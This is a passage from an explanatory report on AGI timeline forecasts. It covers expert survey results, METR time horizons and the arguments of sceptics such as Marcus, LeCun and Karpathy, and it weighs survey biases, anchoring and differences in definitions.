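The panel's short-term forecasts may also be too cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours. As with other tests, this doesn't show that the panel's AGI date is too late.

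### The sceptics' reasons

Gary Marcus gives reasons for doubt but no date. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said people are too ready to credit them with understanding. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, whereas a language model relies on one method, predicting sequences. He also argued that the gains from larger models were fading, using Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as examples. That argument is much weaker after models improved so much on unfamiliar games and long tasks in 2026, but his point about the mind's many parts doesn't depend on it.

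LeCun thinks language models lack memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. In 2024 he said building systems with these abilities would take years, if not a decade. His estimate is later than Hassabis's but earlier than the AI Impacts survey median, although many people describe him as one of the field's leading sceptics.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents could not yet do an employee's job because they lacked continual learning, worked poorly with images and computers, and were not intelligent enough. He expected researchers to solve these problems, but slowly.

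Alexander gives a median of 2034 and explains why the date could be earlier or later. AI might speed up its own development, or it might stall because little training data remains at the level of top human performance, because notes can't replace continual learning, or because computing power runs short around 2028. He treats the time employers take to adopt AI separately, and gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

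### How far to trust the answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied in 2023, and 10% did in the latest round. Grace writes in *FAQ* that her team tries to keep people with strong views from dominating the responses by paying respondents and saying in the invitation only that the survey is about the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey.

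The remaining biases probably make the forecast date too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

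Company researchers know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but their employers also benefit when investors expect AGI soon. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun now runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has spent decades arguing that neural networks are not enough. This is a reason to give more weight to a forecaster's arguments and record than to their professional position, though it does not show that anyone is insincere.

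Earlier forecasts may also influence later ones. AI Impacts' invitation links to its previous results, so some respondents may start from the last published date and adjust it. This effect, called anchoring, would make the forecasts change too slowly when new evidence appears. But it can't be very strong, since the forecast date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

The delay in publishing is easier to measure. The 2042 date was published 21 months after it was collected. In April 2026, the latest large survey result available to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* was still 2047, which AI Impacts had collected in October 2023. The people who gave the 2042 date had not seen most of the recent growth in METR's time horizons.

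Surveys are good evidence of what a group of researchers believed on a particular date, and the AI Impacts rounds show that those beliefs have shifted towards earlier dates. Surveys are much weaker evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, and training in AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its progress.

### Definitions and real disagreement

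Nobody has asked all these forecasters about the same event, so we can't say exactly how much of the spread in their dates comes from differences in wording. Wording probably explains most of the two extremes. The AI Impacts date of 2098 comes from asking a different question, and Huang's claim that AGI already exists comes from a very undemanding definition. Different tests also explain most of the three-year gap between the two Metaculus dates.

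Differing definitions explain less of the gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2050. Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Karpathy and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are all forecasting a system that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work, yet their dates differ by about 20 years. The institute's requirements on cost and agreement might account for several of those years, but probably not most. Even in the Cybernews poll, where everyone had the same definition, 22% said AGI already exists and 4% said it is impossible.

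The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the missing abilities will take to develop. Hassabis and Karpathy both say that AI needs to learn continually and become more reliable, but Hassabis expects AGI about seven years sooner. A survey could test this by giving all respondents the same definition of AGI and asking when they expect each missing ability to be developed.
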